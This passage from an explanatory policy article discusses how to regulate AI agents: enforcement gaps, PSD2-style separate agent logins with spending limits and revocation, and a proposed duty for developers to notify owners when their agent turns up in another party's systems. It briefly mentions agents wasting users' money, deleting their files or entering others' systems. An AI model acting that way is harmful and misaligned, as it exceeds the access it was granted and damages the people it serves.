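The six cybersecurity agencies also want organisations to manage agents within their existing security programmes. Detailed new rules could quickly become outdated. OpenAI's cloud browser, for example, went from having no logins to staying signed in within about two months. Some critics mainly want regulators to enforce the existing rules. An open letter described by Uuk asks the EU to use its full powers and to check what AI companies say about themselves, because the most demanding duties now rely on the companies' own declarations.

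Older laws leave gaps that better enforcement won't close. Data protection law does little for people whose agents waste their money or delete their own files. The AI Act's deployer duties don't apply to private users, who have the least help in setting up an agent safely. The American incident laws can leave a hacked company uninformed, and if it hasn't noticed the theft itself, it can't warn its customers.

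Owners also depend on services to offer narrow credentials, so advice to follow least privilege is of limited use until services offer better choices, voluntarily or because someone requires it.

People used to give budgeting apps their online banking passwords, much as they now sign agents in to shops. The EU's Second Payment Services Directive and its technical standards required banks to give licensed companies access to payment accounts if the customer consents. These companies have to identify themselves to the bank, and permission to read an account doesn't include permission to pay from it. Regulators could ask large email providers and shops for something similar, with separate agent logins, spending limits and an easy way to revoke access.

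This would be expensive to copy. Banks needed years to build the connections, and they were already a heavily regulated industry with fairly similar products. A small online shop might simply ban agents instead. Licensing would also be awkward for free software such as OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers. None of this would stop a criminal who sends an agent into stolen accounts, because the agent can sign in as the victim without identifying itself as an agent.

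A duty to tell the victim would be much less burdensome, since a developer that discovers its agent in somebody else's systems usually knows, or can find out, whose systems they are. A law could require the developer to tell the owner within a few days, whether or not the incident was catastrophic, and whether the agent was a product or part of a test.
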